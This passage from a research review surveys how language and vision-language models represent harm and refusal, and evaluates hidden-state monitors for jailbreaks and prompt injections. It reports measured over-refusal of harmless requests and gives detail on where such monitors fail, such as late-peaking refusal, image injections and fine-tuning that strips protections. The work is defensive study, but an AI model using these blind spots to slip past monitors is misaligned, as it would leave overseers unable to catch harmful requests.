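| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features with the largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest influence by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

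The features with the largest weights move the probe's score three times as much as the shared features but flip half as many answers. A monitor built on this probe would therefore rely partly on features that hardly affect the answer. The gradient ranking alone does no better, so the advantage of the shared features doesn't come simply from choosing features by their influence on the output.

The paper's title claims more than these results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flips 18.1 per cent of answers, so the model does use something along that direction. Choosing the probe's features by weight alone failed, but the 16 features in the second row, which were chosen from the same probe by both weight and activation, flip almost as many answers as the whole direction.

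Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar division in a broader survey of features, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, features mostly reflected the words in the input. In the last third, they mostly raised the probability of particular output words. Few features in any layer did both. One feature at layer 8 activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and amplifying it very strongly only made the model repeat "school". Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output roughly doubled how often steering produced the intended words.

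Tiwari and colleagues studied one model and one layer in detail. They also tried a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder captured only 26 per cent of that probe's score. Removing features barely changed the original probe's predictions, because most of its signal lay in the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder had missed. Anyone who uses this method therefore has to check first how much of the probe's score the autoencoder captures.

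### A flipped answer isn't an honest one

Across 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The features seem to supply evidence for "True", so removing them makes "False" more likely whether or not the statement is true, which corrects some lies and creates others.

The counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Of its "True" answers, 12 per cent flipped, compared with 4 per cent of its "False" ones. If the model had followed the instruction perfectly, its accuracy would have been zero, not 40 per cent. The experiment is better evidence about what makes this model answer "True" than about how it deceives.

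### Knowing and saying

Both studies show that a property can be read from many directions or features, only some of which affect the answer. The Alomana team goes further and calls detection and action independent faculties. Their main evidence is that Llama refuses questions about invented entities even though its detection and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular. But Llama answers questions about real entities, so some signal that distinguishes real from invented entities must reach its output. The team accepts this and says that their directions don't capture the signal's route. The claim of independence is therefore too strong, especially since the whole truth direction in Gemma 2 9B and the "unknown entity" feature in Gemma 2 2B both affect what the model says.

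The effect of a push also depends on the behaviour researchers want. One direction may be enough to produce refusals, because refusals to different questions have much in common, whereas correct answers don't. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) pushed seven models along a direction that separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions. They tried six strengths on each model and corrected none of the wrong answers. A single direction computed from hundreds of unrelated questions can't contain the answer to each of them. The lack of any corrections may also mean that the pushes barely changed the output, since random changes would probably produce a right answer occasionally. Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the direction has no causal role or their pushes were badly tuned.

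Steering can fail even when a model is able to give the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong. A probe identified these failures with a modest balanced accuracy of 62 per cent. None of 29 steering set-ups, tested on 1,273 questions, improved the model's accuracy. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did no harm. Liu concludes that the failure signal overlaps with directions the model needs to answer the question. Failed steering is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a signal.

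Sometimes chance decides between a true answer and a false one. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times each, with some randomness in the choice of words. On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. It sometimes named the capital of Myanmar correctly as Naypyidaw and sometimes as Yangon, and the rest of the text followed from that choice. Replacing one hidden state in a false run with the matching state from a correct run repaired 33 per cent of answers at the most effective of the 28 layers, compared with 10 per cent when the model tried again. The reverse swap spoiled up to 88 per cent of correct answers. Akarlar infers that the model falls into false answers more easily than it recovers from them, but each figure rests on 24 trials, and the 88 per cent figure has no comparable baseline. A model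 that is right on only 10 per cent of fresh attempts would have given many of those wrong answers without the swap.

Before the model generates its first word, its hidden state is identical in correct and false runs of the same prompt, so a probe at that point can only estimate the odds of a false answer. Akarlar's probe estimated them with a correlation of 0.78 across all the prompts, but the correlation was not significant within any of the three largest groups of prompts, such as those about invented theorems and treaties. The probe had mostly learned which kinds of prompt tend to produce false answers.

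## Is recognising harm separate from refusing?

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 could represent either recognising harm or refusing. Cases where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one can help tell the two apart. Experiments on text models show that recognition and refusal are different signals, although recognition helps to trigger refusal. An image can also change how readily a model refuses without changing how it processes the request.

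### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were missing. This suggested that refusal forms partly after the request has ended. They therefore compared the hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, template included. The model can draw on the full request at both positions.

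They built one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions fell closer to. One version of the score is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster. A higher score puts the state closer to the refused harmful requests.

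| Request | Closer cluster at last request token | Closer cluster at last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, hidden states cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the prompt they cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examines the neighbouring tokens, and only the last request token showed the harm pattern in every model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that the hidden states of wrongly refused requests overlap with those of answered ones.

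Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can't establish whether recognising harm is separate from refusing. The model might misjudge the exceptions by the end of the prompt, in which case the last token would still represent harm, but incorrectly.

### Asking the model to judge harm

To test causation, Zhao and colleagues computed two steering vectors. The harmfulness direction is the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last request token, and the refusal direction is the corresponding difference at the last prompt token. Their cosine similarity is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them.

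Zhao and colleagues therefore put the request inside a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They illustrate the result with two requests.

| Request | No push | Push along harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a weapon | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

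The harmfulness direction produces refusals in ordinary chat but "Certainly" here, so it doesn't simply promote one kind of word. This is good evidence that it changes the model's judgement of harm.

The evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged is weaker. "No" is the right answer about the cake, but it is also a common way to start a refusal. In the second row, adding the refusal direction changes "Certainly" to "No", which wrongly labels a dangerous request harmless. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the direction triggering words that mean refusal. But if the direction produces "No" regardless of the model's judgement, the "No" about the cake can't show that the judgement is unchanged. Answers that don't resemble refusals, such as A and B, would make a better test.

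The two signals are also connected, since increasing the harm signal causes refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tests this connection in OLMo, an open language model, by transplanting parts of the hidden state from one prompt to another. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing as the transplant covered more of the directions that represent moral content, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction for harm. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

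### A harm signal that outlasts refusal

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. They report that this changed the models' replies but had "minimal impact" on the harm signal. This is likely because training a model to comply only has to change what it writes, and doesn't reward it for losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning aimed at the harm signal itself would be a harder test.

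Models may also learn some of the harm signal before they learn to refuse. According to *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory forum post, harmfulness directions taken from the model late in pretraining, before it learned to act as an assistant, can modestly steer the finished chat model. Directions taken after assistant training steer it much more effectively.

Zhao and colleagues used this finding to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which needs no second model. It takes the hidden state at the last token of a request and classifies the request by which cluster that state is closer to. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on requests that the monitored model had failed to refuse. For requests that used persuasion on Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75 per cent correctly and Llama Guard 17.8 per cent. Across the types of attack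 they tested, Latent Guard performed comparably to Llama Guard or better. It was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

The 75 per cent figure comes from one model and one of the categories where Latent Guard performed best. All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so the figure does not measure false alarms. The wrongly refused requests provide a partial check for false alarms, but a deployed monitor would need testing on ordinary traffic.

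Later detectors that read harm from hidden states are more accurate, though their advantage over the best guard models looks smaller. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports probes that identify harmful prompts with up to 99 per cent accuracy before the model writes anything, including when it goes on to comply. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that follows the harm signal from layer to layer. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, it had an F1 score of 98.4, against 96.9 for the strongest guard model tested. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

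### Training the two signals to move together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning to try to correct models that register harm but answer anyway. They started with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B the directions were similar around layer 12 and far apart in the late layers, so whether the signals look separate depends on which layer one measures.

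They computed another pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The harm signal often appeared in these tokens even when it had been weak at the end of the request, so in those cases the model represented harm while generating the harmful answer.

For the prompt, the training measures how strongly each direction is present:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{request}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{prompt}}, v_{\text{ref}}),$$

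where $h_{\text{request}}$ and $h_{\text{prompt}}$ are the states at the last request token and the last prompt token. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The same losses apply to the directions computed from replies. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its replies to harmless requests unchanged.

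Chua and colleagues call this coupling. Neither formula compares the two signals, but training links them by raising both on every harmful prompt and lowering both on every harmless one. The cosine similarity between the two directions rose in the trained layers and stayed high in later layers.

The attack score in this table measures how far replies complied with harmful requests. It is a judge model's average rating across four types of attack, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot test whether a model refuses harmless requests.

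| Model | Attack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 66.8 → 67.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 71.4 → 71.7 |
| Llama 70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 79.3 → 79.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 79.8 → 78.5 |

The smaller models became much safer with almost no drawbacks. The larger models refused more harmless requests on both tests, and Qwen 72B refused more than five times as many on CoCoNot as before.

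Coupling explains only part of the drop in attack scores. Chua and colleagues also trained versions of the two small models without the coupling losses and tested them on three of the attacks. Llama's score fell from 0.49 to 0.23 without coupling and to 0.12 with it. Qwen's fell from 0.63 to 0.40 without coupling and to 0.17 with it. The coupling losses account for about 30 per cent of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. They also reduced needless refusals on XSTest in both models.

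Coupling strengthens an existing harm signal, so it helps least with requests that produce only a weak one. A modest amount of hostile fine-tuning also undoes the protection, about as easily as it undoes ordinary refusal training.

### What coupling does to a monitor

Latent Guard is useful because its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and a harm monitor flags 15 of those 20. If coupling recognition to refusal makes the model refuse those 15, it answers only the five that the monitor misses. The monitor is then redundant on these requests, and its detection rate on successful attacks falls from 75 per cent to zero. The system is no less safe, because the same five requests get past both the model and the monitor in either case.

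Coupling is mainly a risk if something later damages refusal. In ordinary models, the harm signal survived fine-tuning for compliance, so a monitor could still detect harmful requests that the model no longer refused. In a coupled model, the same fine-tuning might weaken the harm signal along with refusal. Needless refusals could also become harder to detect. Latent Guard detects them because the harm signal stays low while the model refuses, but in a coupled model the signal may rise with refusal.

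Chua and colleagues didn't test a monitor, so these effects are only predictions. Someone could check them by running Latent Guard on a model before coupling, after coupling and after fine-tuning for compliance. The monitor would need new directions each time, since Chua and colleagues had to recompute theirs every 200 training steps as the hidden states changed.

### How a blank image changes refusal

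In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones.

They analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells harmful from harmless requests from how willing it is to refuse. The theory treats each request as having an evidence score for harm. Scores for harmful requests are higher on average, both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the model refuses any request above a threshold. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ the share of harmless requests refused, then

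$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The separation $d'$ is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a lower $c$ means more refusals.

With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0 per cent of the harmless requests and 90.1 per cent of the harmful ones. Adding the blank image raised these rates to 74.1 and 96.8 per cent. The model's bias towards refusing became much stronger (its criterion fell from −0.52 to −1.25), and it became somewhat worse at telling the groups apart (its separation fell from 1.53 to 1.19).

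The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The largest drop in refusals of harmful requests among the looser settings was 32.5 percentage points. Refusal rates for both groups of requests changed clearly in 14 settings, and in each of these the two rates moved in the same direction. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect, but neutral text of the same length did not in 11 of 15 settings. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same method to text models and finds that system prompts also affect the threshold more than the separation between the two groups.

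A shift in $c$ describes a change in behaviour but doesn't show what caused it inside the model. The refusal rates would be the same whether the threshold moved or the image made every request look slightly more harmful and the threshold stayed fixed. Placing the image after the request helps separate these explanations, because these models process tokens from left to right and a later image can't affect the hidden states at the request tokens. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order.

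The harm signal at the last request token must therefore have been the same with and without the image. A monitor that read only that position would give the same score in both cases, even though the model's behaviour changed. This is useful if the image is blank, but a serious gap if the image has content. The model could still reassess the request at later tokens, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether its judgement of harm changes.

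### Tracing the shift inside the model

Zhang and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the image to test whether they pick up the effect from it. In four of five models, refusal clearly moved back towards its level without an image. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without the image, 82 with it, and 55 with the image present but attention to it blocked.

A refusal signal computed with Zhao and colleagues' procedure moved in the same direction as refusal in three of the five models. In Kimi-VL, refusals rose by 19 percentage points with the image, but the signal predicted a fall of 2 points. The same signal separated refused from answered text requests with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest of the three reported, so a detector that works very well on text can still miss a change caused by an image.

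A further experiment in Qwen3-VL-8B changed the hidden state directly. It took the average change that the image makes at the last prompt token, halfway through the network, and added it to the hidden state for text requests or subtracted it for requests with an image. It also tested random changes of the same length.

| Condition | Refused, of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Text only | 44 |
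| Text plus the image's change | 65 |
| Text plus a random change | 39 |
| With blank image | 81 |
| Image's change removed | 64 |
| Random change removed | 79 |

Changing one hidden state, at the end of the prompt, reproduces or removes about half of the image's effect. This is strong evidence that the state influences refusal in this model, and the random changes rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

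### Do models use harm in the image itself?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request and not on the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two teams' results on harmful requests nearly match. Both tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and adding a blank image raised its refusals of harmful requests from 97.0 to 98.5 per cent in one study and from 96.9 to 98.5 per cent in the other. The model already refused nearly all of these requests, so the rate could hardly rise further. The large increase, from 50.3 to 77.6 per cent, appeared only on the harmless but risky-sounding requests that Zhang and colleagues added. Text does matter most in clear cases, but an image can change whether the model refuses a borderline request.

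Li and colleagues searched ten vision-language models for safety neurons, single numbers inside the network that help cause refusal. They used probes to pick candidates, replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests, and kept the candidates for which this reduced the probability of refusal more than it did for control neurons. Other neurons can take over when one is switched off, so they ran the search three times, keeping the neurons already found switched off.

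For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, and silencing them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful images, they found zero to nine, and silencing them had no consistent effect. In whole hidden states, about five directions captured safety for text, while at least 50 were needed for images. Models may therefore handle harmful images through many weak contributions, which a search for strong single neurons would miss.

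When asked neutrally to list the steps of the activity shown, the models refused for 10 to 93 per cent of harmful images, depending on the model. They refused 62 to 100 per cent of the time when the image contained the harmful request as written words. A model that reads text in a picture can apply what it learned from text, but it can't do this with a harmful scene that contains no words. *V-DEAL* (2026) reports a related weakness for video, where harmful footage shows up in the hidden states but doesn't produce a strong enough refusal signal.

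Refusal rates also can't always show whether a model recognised the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore judges each reply separately for recognition and refusal. It calls a refusal that shows no recognition of the harm a "blind refusal", and a reply that shows recognition but helps anyway "informed compliance". These judgements rely on the written reply, so a model that registers harm internally but never mentions it is counted as not recognising it.

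The opposite failure is to decline a question despite seeing the answer. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three vision-language models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. On one standard set of questions, the instruction raised the abstention rate from 0 to 32 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 7 to 44 per cent in Phi-3-Vision.

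They then corrupted the image and measured how much the logit of the reply's first token fell. The image still influenced that token when the model abstained, which they take as evidence that the model could still see the answer. But in those cases the first token is part of the abstention, so the measurement shows that the decision to abstain depends on the image. A model might well abstain because something in the picture is unclear.

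Their intervention is more convincing. They computed a direction from the difference between abstaining and answering, and suppressing it made all three models answer from the image again, so the information needed for those answers must still have been available. This worked in Phi-3-Vision even though its abstaining and answering states largely overlapped along the direction, so a direction that would make a poor detector could still control the reply.

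## How well do hidden states reveal unsafe images, audio and text?

Vision-language and omni models receive screenshots, photographs and speech as well as text, so a monitor that has learned to recognise harm only in text can miss it in images and audio. Several teams have built detectors that read a multimodal model's hidden states after it processes the prompt but before it writes anything. These detectors mainly target jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or screenshot to override what the user or operator asked for. The best detectors catch nearly every attack on some test sets and add little computation. However, their accuracy depends heavily on the examples their developers chose, and they can mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for unsafe ones.

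### Looking for refusal words

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, measured how strongly a model's intermediate layers lean towards refusing. To build a list of refusal tokens, they started with words that vision-language models often use when they decline harmful requests. They then applied the logit lens at the last position of harmful prompts and added any refusal-related tokens that ranked in a layer's top five. The final list has 20 tokens, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous".

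Let $r$ be a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for all others. The score at layer $\ell$ is

$$F_\ell = \cos(W_U h_\ell,\; r),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last position. To choose layers, the team averaged this score over a handful of unsafe prompts and a handful of safe ones. They kept the range of layers in which the gap between the two averages was larger than at the final layer, which in LLaVA-1.6-7B meant layers 16 to 29. The detector adds up a new prompt's scores across that range and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. It has no weights to train, and the extra work is one multiplication by the output matrix for each chosen layer.

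The table gives the AUROC on three vision-language models. The harmless examples for the two image sets come from MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding.

| Test set | Input | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Text | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | Text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Images and text | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | Images and text | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

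HiddenDetect beat every method Jiang and colleagues compared it with. But MM-Vet questions differ from the harmful prompts in style as well as in harmfulness, which makes the near-perfect result on MM-SafetyBench less impressive. The AUROC is lower on XSTest, which is harder because its safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. The choice of layers also matters. In a separate test on FigImg, the AUROC was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 with only the remaining layers. Several of the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers are worded much like the image test sets, so the chosen layers may work better on those sets than on new attacks.

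### Harm without a lean towards refusal

HiddenDetect reads the last position of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that a text model's state tracks whether it will refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. If a model represents a request as harmful but is about to comply, the refusal words may score low. The list also includes words that describe harm, such as "criminal", so the detector can catch some of these cases, but only if the model's recognition of harm raises the scores of those words. The weakness shows in Jiang and colleagues' own measurements, where the refusal signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreak prompts than for direct requests, and later still for jailbreaks with certain images. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late.

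*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested HiddenDetect on attacks that had succeeded against the model. With at most 5 per cent false positives, it caught 34 to 55 per cent of them on LLaVA-1.5, depending on the type of attack. Suppressed refusal is a plausible reason for the low detection rate, but the strict threshold also lowers it. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.846 corresponds to catching about 42 per cent of attacks at that false positive rate. Comparing the scores of successful and failed attacks of the same type would show how much of the shortfall comes from suppressed refusal.

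*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) reports a second retest of HiddenDetect, with an even stricter threshold and with prompt injections included. HiddenDetect caught 83 per cent of text jailbreaks but 30 per cent of text injections, 9 per cent of image injections and none of 200 image jailbreaks. A lean towards refusal is probably the wrong sign for detecting many injections, because the planted instruction may ask for something that would be acceptable if the user had requested it. A detector such as Latent Guard, which reads the model's representation of harm at the end of the request, might catch some of the jailbreaks that HiddenDetect misses, but would have the same difficulty with injections.

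### Comparing a prompt with stored examples

Azov and colleagues' own detector, SALLIE, needs no list of words. They ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples through a model and stored the hidden state at the last position of each, layer by layer. The examples include text and images, jailbreaks and injections, all in one pool. For a new prompt, the detector finds the $k$ stored states closest to the prompt's own state at each layer and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

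$$p_\ell = \frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest}}{k}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}} p_\ell.$$

If three of the five nearest states are malicious at one layer and all five at another, the average is 0.8. SALLIE flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold. Text and images use the same pool of examples, but each has its own $k$, layers and threshold. Azov and colleagues chose these settings on separate validation data to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging no more than 0.1 per cent of harmless inputs.

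This method always gives a verdict, however far the nearest stored examples are. Earlier anomaly detectors took the opposite approach. They learned what harmless inputs look like and flagged anything far from them. Hua and colleagues, who developed representational contrastive scoring (RCS) in 2025, criticised such detectors for confusing new kinds of harmless input with malicious ones. Their remedy is to measure the distance to both groups. In outline, the score is

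$$s(x) = d_{\text{harmless}}(x) - d_{\text{malicious}}(x).$$

Suppose a new kind of harmless document lies 9 units from the nearest harmless examples and 10 from the nearest malicious ones. An anomaly detector that allows a distance of at most 5 from the harmless examples would flag it. The contrastive score is 9 − 10 = −1, and the negative sign means the document is closer to the harmless group. RCS learns a projection of the hidden state that separates the groups better before computing this score at selected layers. One version, KCD, uses distances to nearby examples, while the other, MCD, uses Mahalanobis distances, which account for the spread of each group, much as the Fisher discriminant does.

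Azov and colleagues tested KCD and SALLIE on the same three small models, with the same stored examples and the same rule for choosing thresholds. They also asked two commercial models to judge each input directly. The test set had 1,559 malicious and 1,060 harmless inputs. The RCS figures are averages over three training runs.

| Detector | F1, text | F1, images | Harmless texts flagged | Harmless images flagged |
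|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |
| RCS, Phi-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 32% | 9% |
| RCS, Gemma-3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 4% | 34% |
| RCS, SmolVLM2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 7% | 1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as judge | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as judge | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% |

F1 overstates how well the detectors would work in use, because more than half of the test inputs are attacks. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 646 image attacks but also flagged 11 per cent of harmless images. If one image in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 images would produce 100 correct alarms and about 1,090 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

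The contrastive score did not prevent false alarms on unfamiliar inputs in this test. In one training run on Phi-3.5, RCS flagged 347 of 600 harmless texts, compared with 3 for SALLIE. The developers of a competing detector ran the comparison using their own implementation and threshold rule, and the results varied a lot between training runs. The results are better evidence that RCS is sensitive to its settings than that the contrastive idea is wrong.

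SALLIE has the same sensitivity. Every threshold in the table kept false positives within the 0.1 per cent limit on the validation data, but the rate on new harmless inputs reached 11 per cent. In the Phi-3.5 image setting, the threshold was so low that SALLIE flagged an image when only about 6 per cent of its neighbours were malicious. When Azov and colleagues used a simpler configuration and adjusted only the threshold, the F1 on images rose to 0.99, with no false alarms on 460 harmless images. But the validation data had favoured the worse configuration, so anyone following the full procedure would have deployed it.

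The same simpler configuration worked well on Gemma-4-E2B, which was not used to choose it, with an F1 of 0.98 on images and 0.79 on text. Results on SmolVLM2 were poor under every configuration. Azov and colleagues suggest that differences in safety training may affect how clearly models separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, but the models also differ in size, architecture and data.

### Choosing what to read by intervention

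Gan and colleagues also built a detector, and they used intervention to decide which parts of the hidden state it should read. For each layer, they learned a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every number in the layer's output $h$. The mask turns those numbers down, and training adjusts it so that a model that would have complied with a jailbreak begins its reply with "Sorry" instead:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 + \mathrm{CE}\big(f((1-m)\odot h),\ \text{"Sorry"}\big).$$

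Here $f$ stands for the rest of the model, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and CE is a loss that falls as "Sorry" becomes more likely. The first term penalises large masks, so only numbers that matter for the change keep high values. The team calls these numbers JailNeurons, and at the settings it used, they made up less than 2 per cent of the total.

The detector reads these numbers at every third or fifth layer and passes them to a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. A few hundred examples are enough to train it. The team tested the detector on four vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each. When its malicious training examples came from JailBreakV, a varied collection of attacks, it caught 94 per cent of attacks of an unseen type on LLaVA-1.5 and 85 per cent on Janus-Pro, with a false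 positive rate of no more than 5 per cent.

Choosing numbers by their effect on the output made the monitor more accurate. On LLaVA, a classifier that read every number in the same layers caught 87 per cent of the unseen attacks but also flagged 44 per cent of harmless text prompts. With only the JailNeurons, detection rose to 94 per cent and false alarms fell to 2 per cent. With principal component analysis, a common method for compressing hidden states, the false alarm rate on the same prompts was 63 per cent.

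The evidence that the JailNeurons play a causal role is less complete. Turning them down in one layer raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 0.20 and 0.46, whereas turning down five times as many randomly chosen values left it at 0.005 or less. But the team had trained the masks to produce this word. Masks trained to produce an unrelated word would be a fairer control, because they would show how easily an optimised mask can force any chosen output.

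### Harmful or merely unfamiliar?

Gan and colleagues tested whether their detector had learned to recognize harm by keeping the same attacks and changing the harmless training data. The table shows how many harmless inputs each version of the detector flagged on LLaVA. The last two columns cover tasks for software agents that operate a screen or a phone.

| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | Multiple choice with images | Text only | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
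|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (open questions about images) | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Multiple choice with images | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text only | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Each version was perfect on held-out examples of the harmless data it had trained on. But when all the harmless examples are text and many of the attacks contain images, a classifier can do well by detecting images. Results were worse for MiniGPT-4, where the version trained on multiple-choice questions flagged 73 per cent of MM-Vet questions and 87 per cent of text prompts. Varied harmless data largely solved the problem in these tests, so collecting harmless examples deserves as much care as collecting attacks.

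Even with good training data, the detector still flags some harmless inputs on sensitive topics. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the best version flagged 39 per cent on LLaVA and 28 per cent on Janus-Pro. On XSTest the figures were 17 and 9 per cent. It also flagged some requests to list key events from the Second World War. The detector seems to respond partly to the topic, not only to harmful intent. Gan and colleagues regard the two benchmarks as stress tests that don't represent ordinary use. That is a fair point about the average false positive rate, but historians, doctors and security researchers ask such questions every day.

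Generalisation to new attacks is also easy to overestimate. The three trained detectors tested on FigStep, a popular set of image jailbreaks, each catch nearly all of it in at least one model. These are Gan and colleagues' detector, SALLIE, and a third by Verma and colleagues, covered below. But all three teams trained on JailBreakV, and Gan and colleagues note that some of its examples come from FigStep, so FigStep is not a new kind of attack for any of the detectors. When Gan and colleagues trained on FigStep alone, their detector caught only 52 per cent of the unseen attack type on LLaVA, compared with 94 per cent after training on JailBreakV.

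The best setting for the mask also differed between models. The best cut-off for JailNeurons was 0.4 on LLaVA, but on Janus-Pro, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered detection of the unseen attacks from 85 to 62 per cent. The team reported the settings that performed best on the test sets, so a developer without examples of the new attack might not find them. In a separate test, the detector caught 90 per cent of attacks that the team had designed to evade it.

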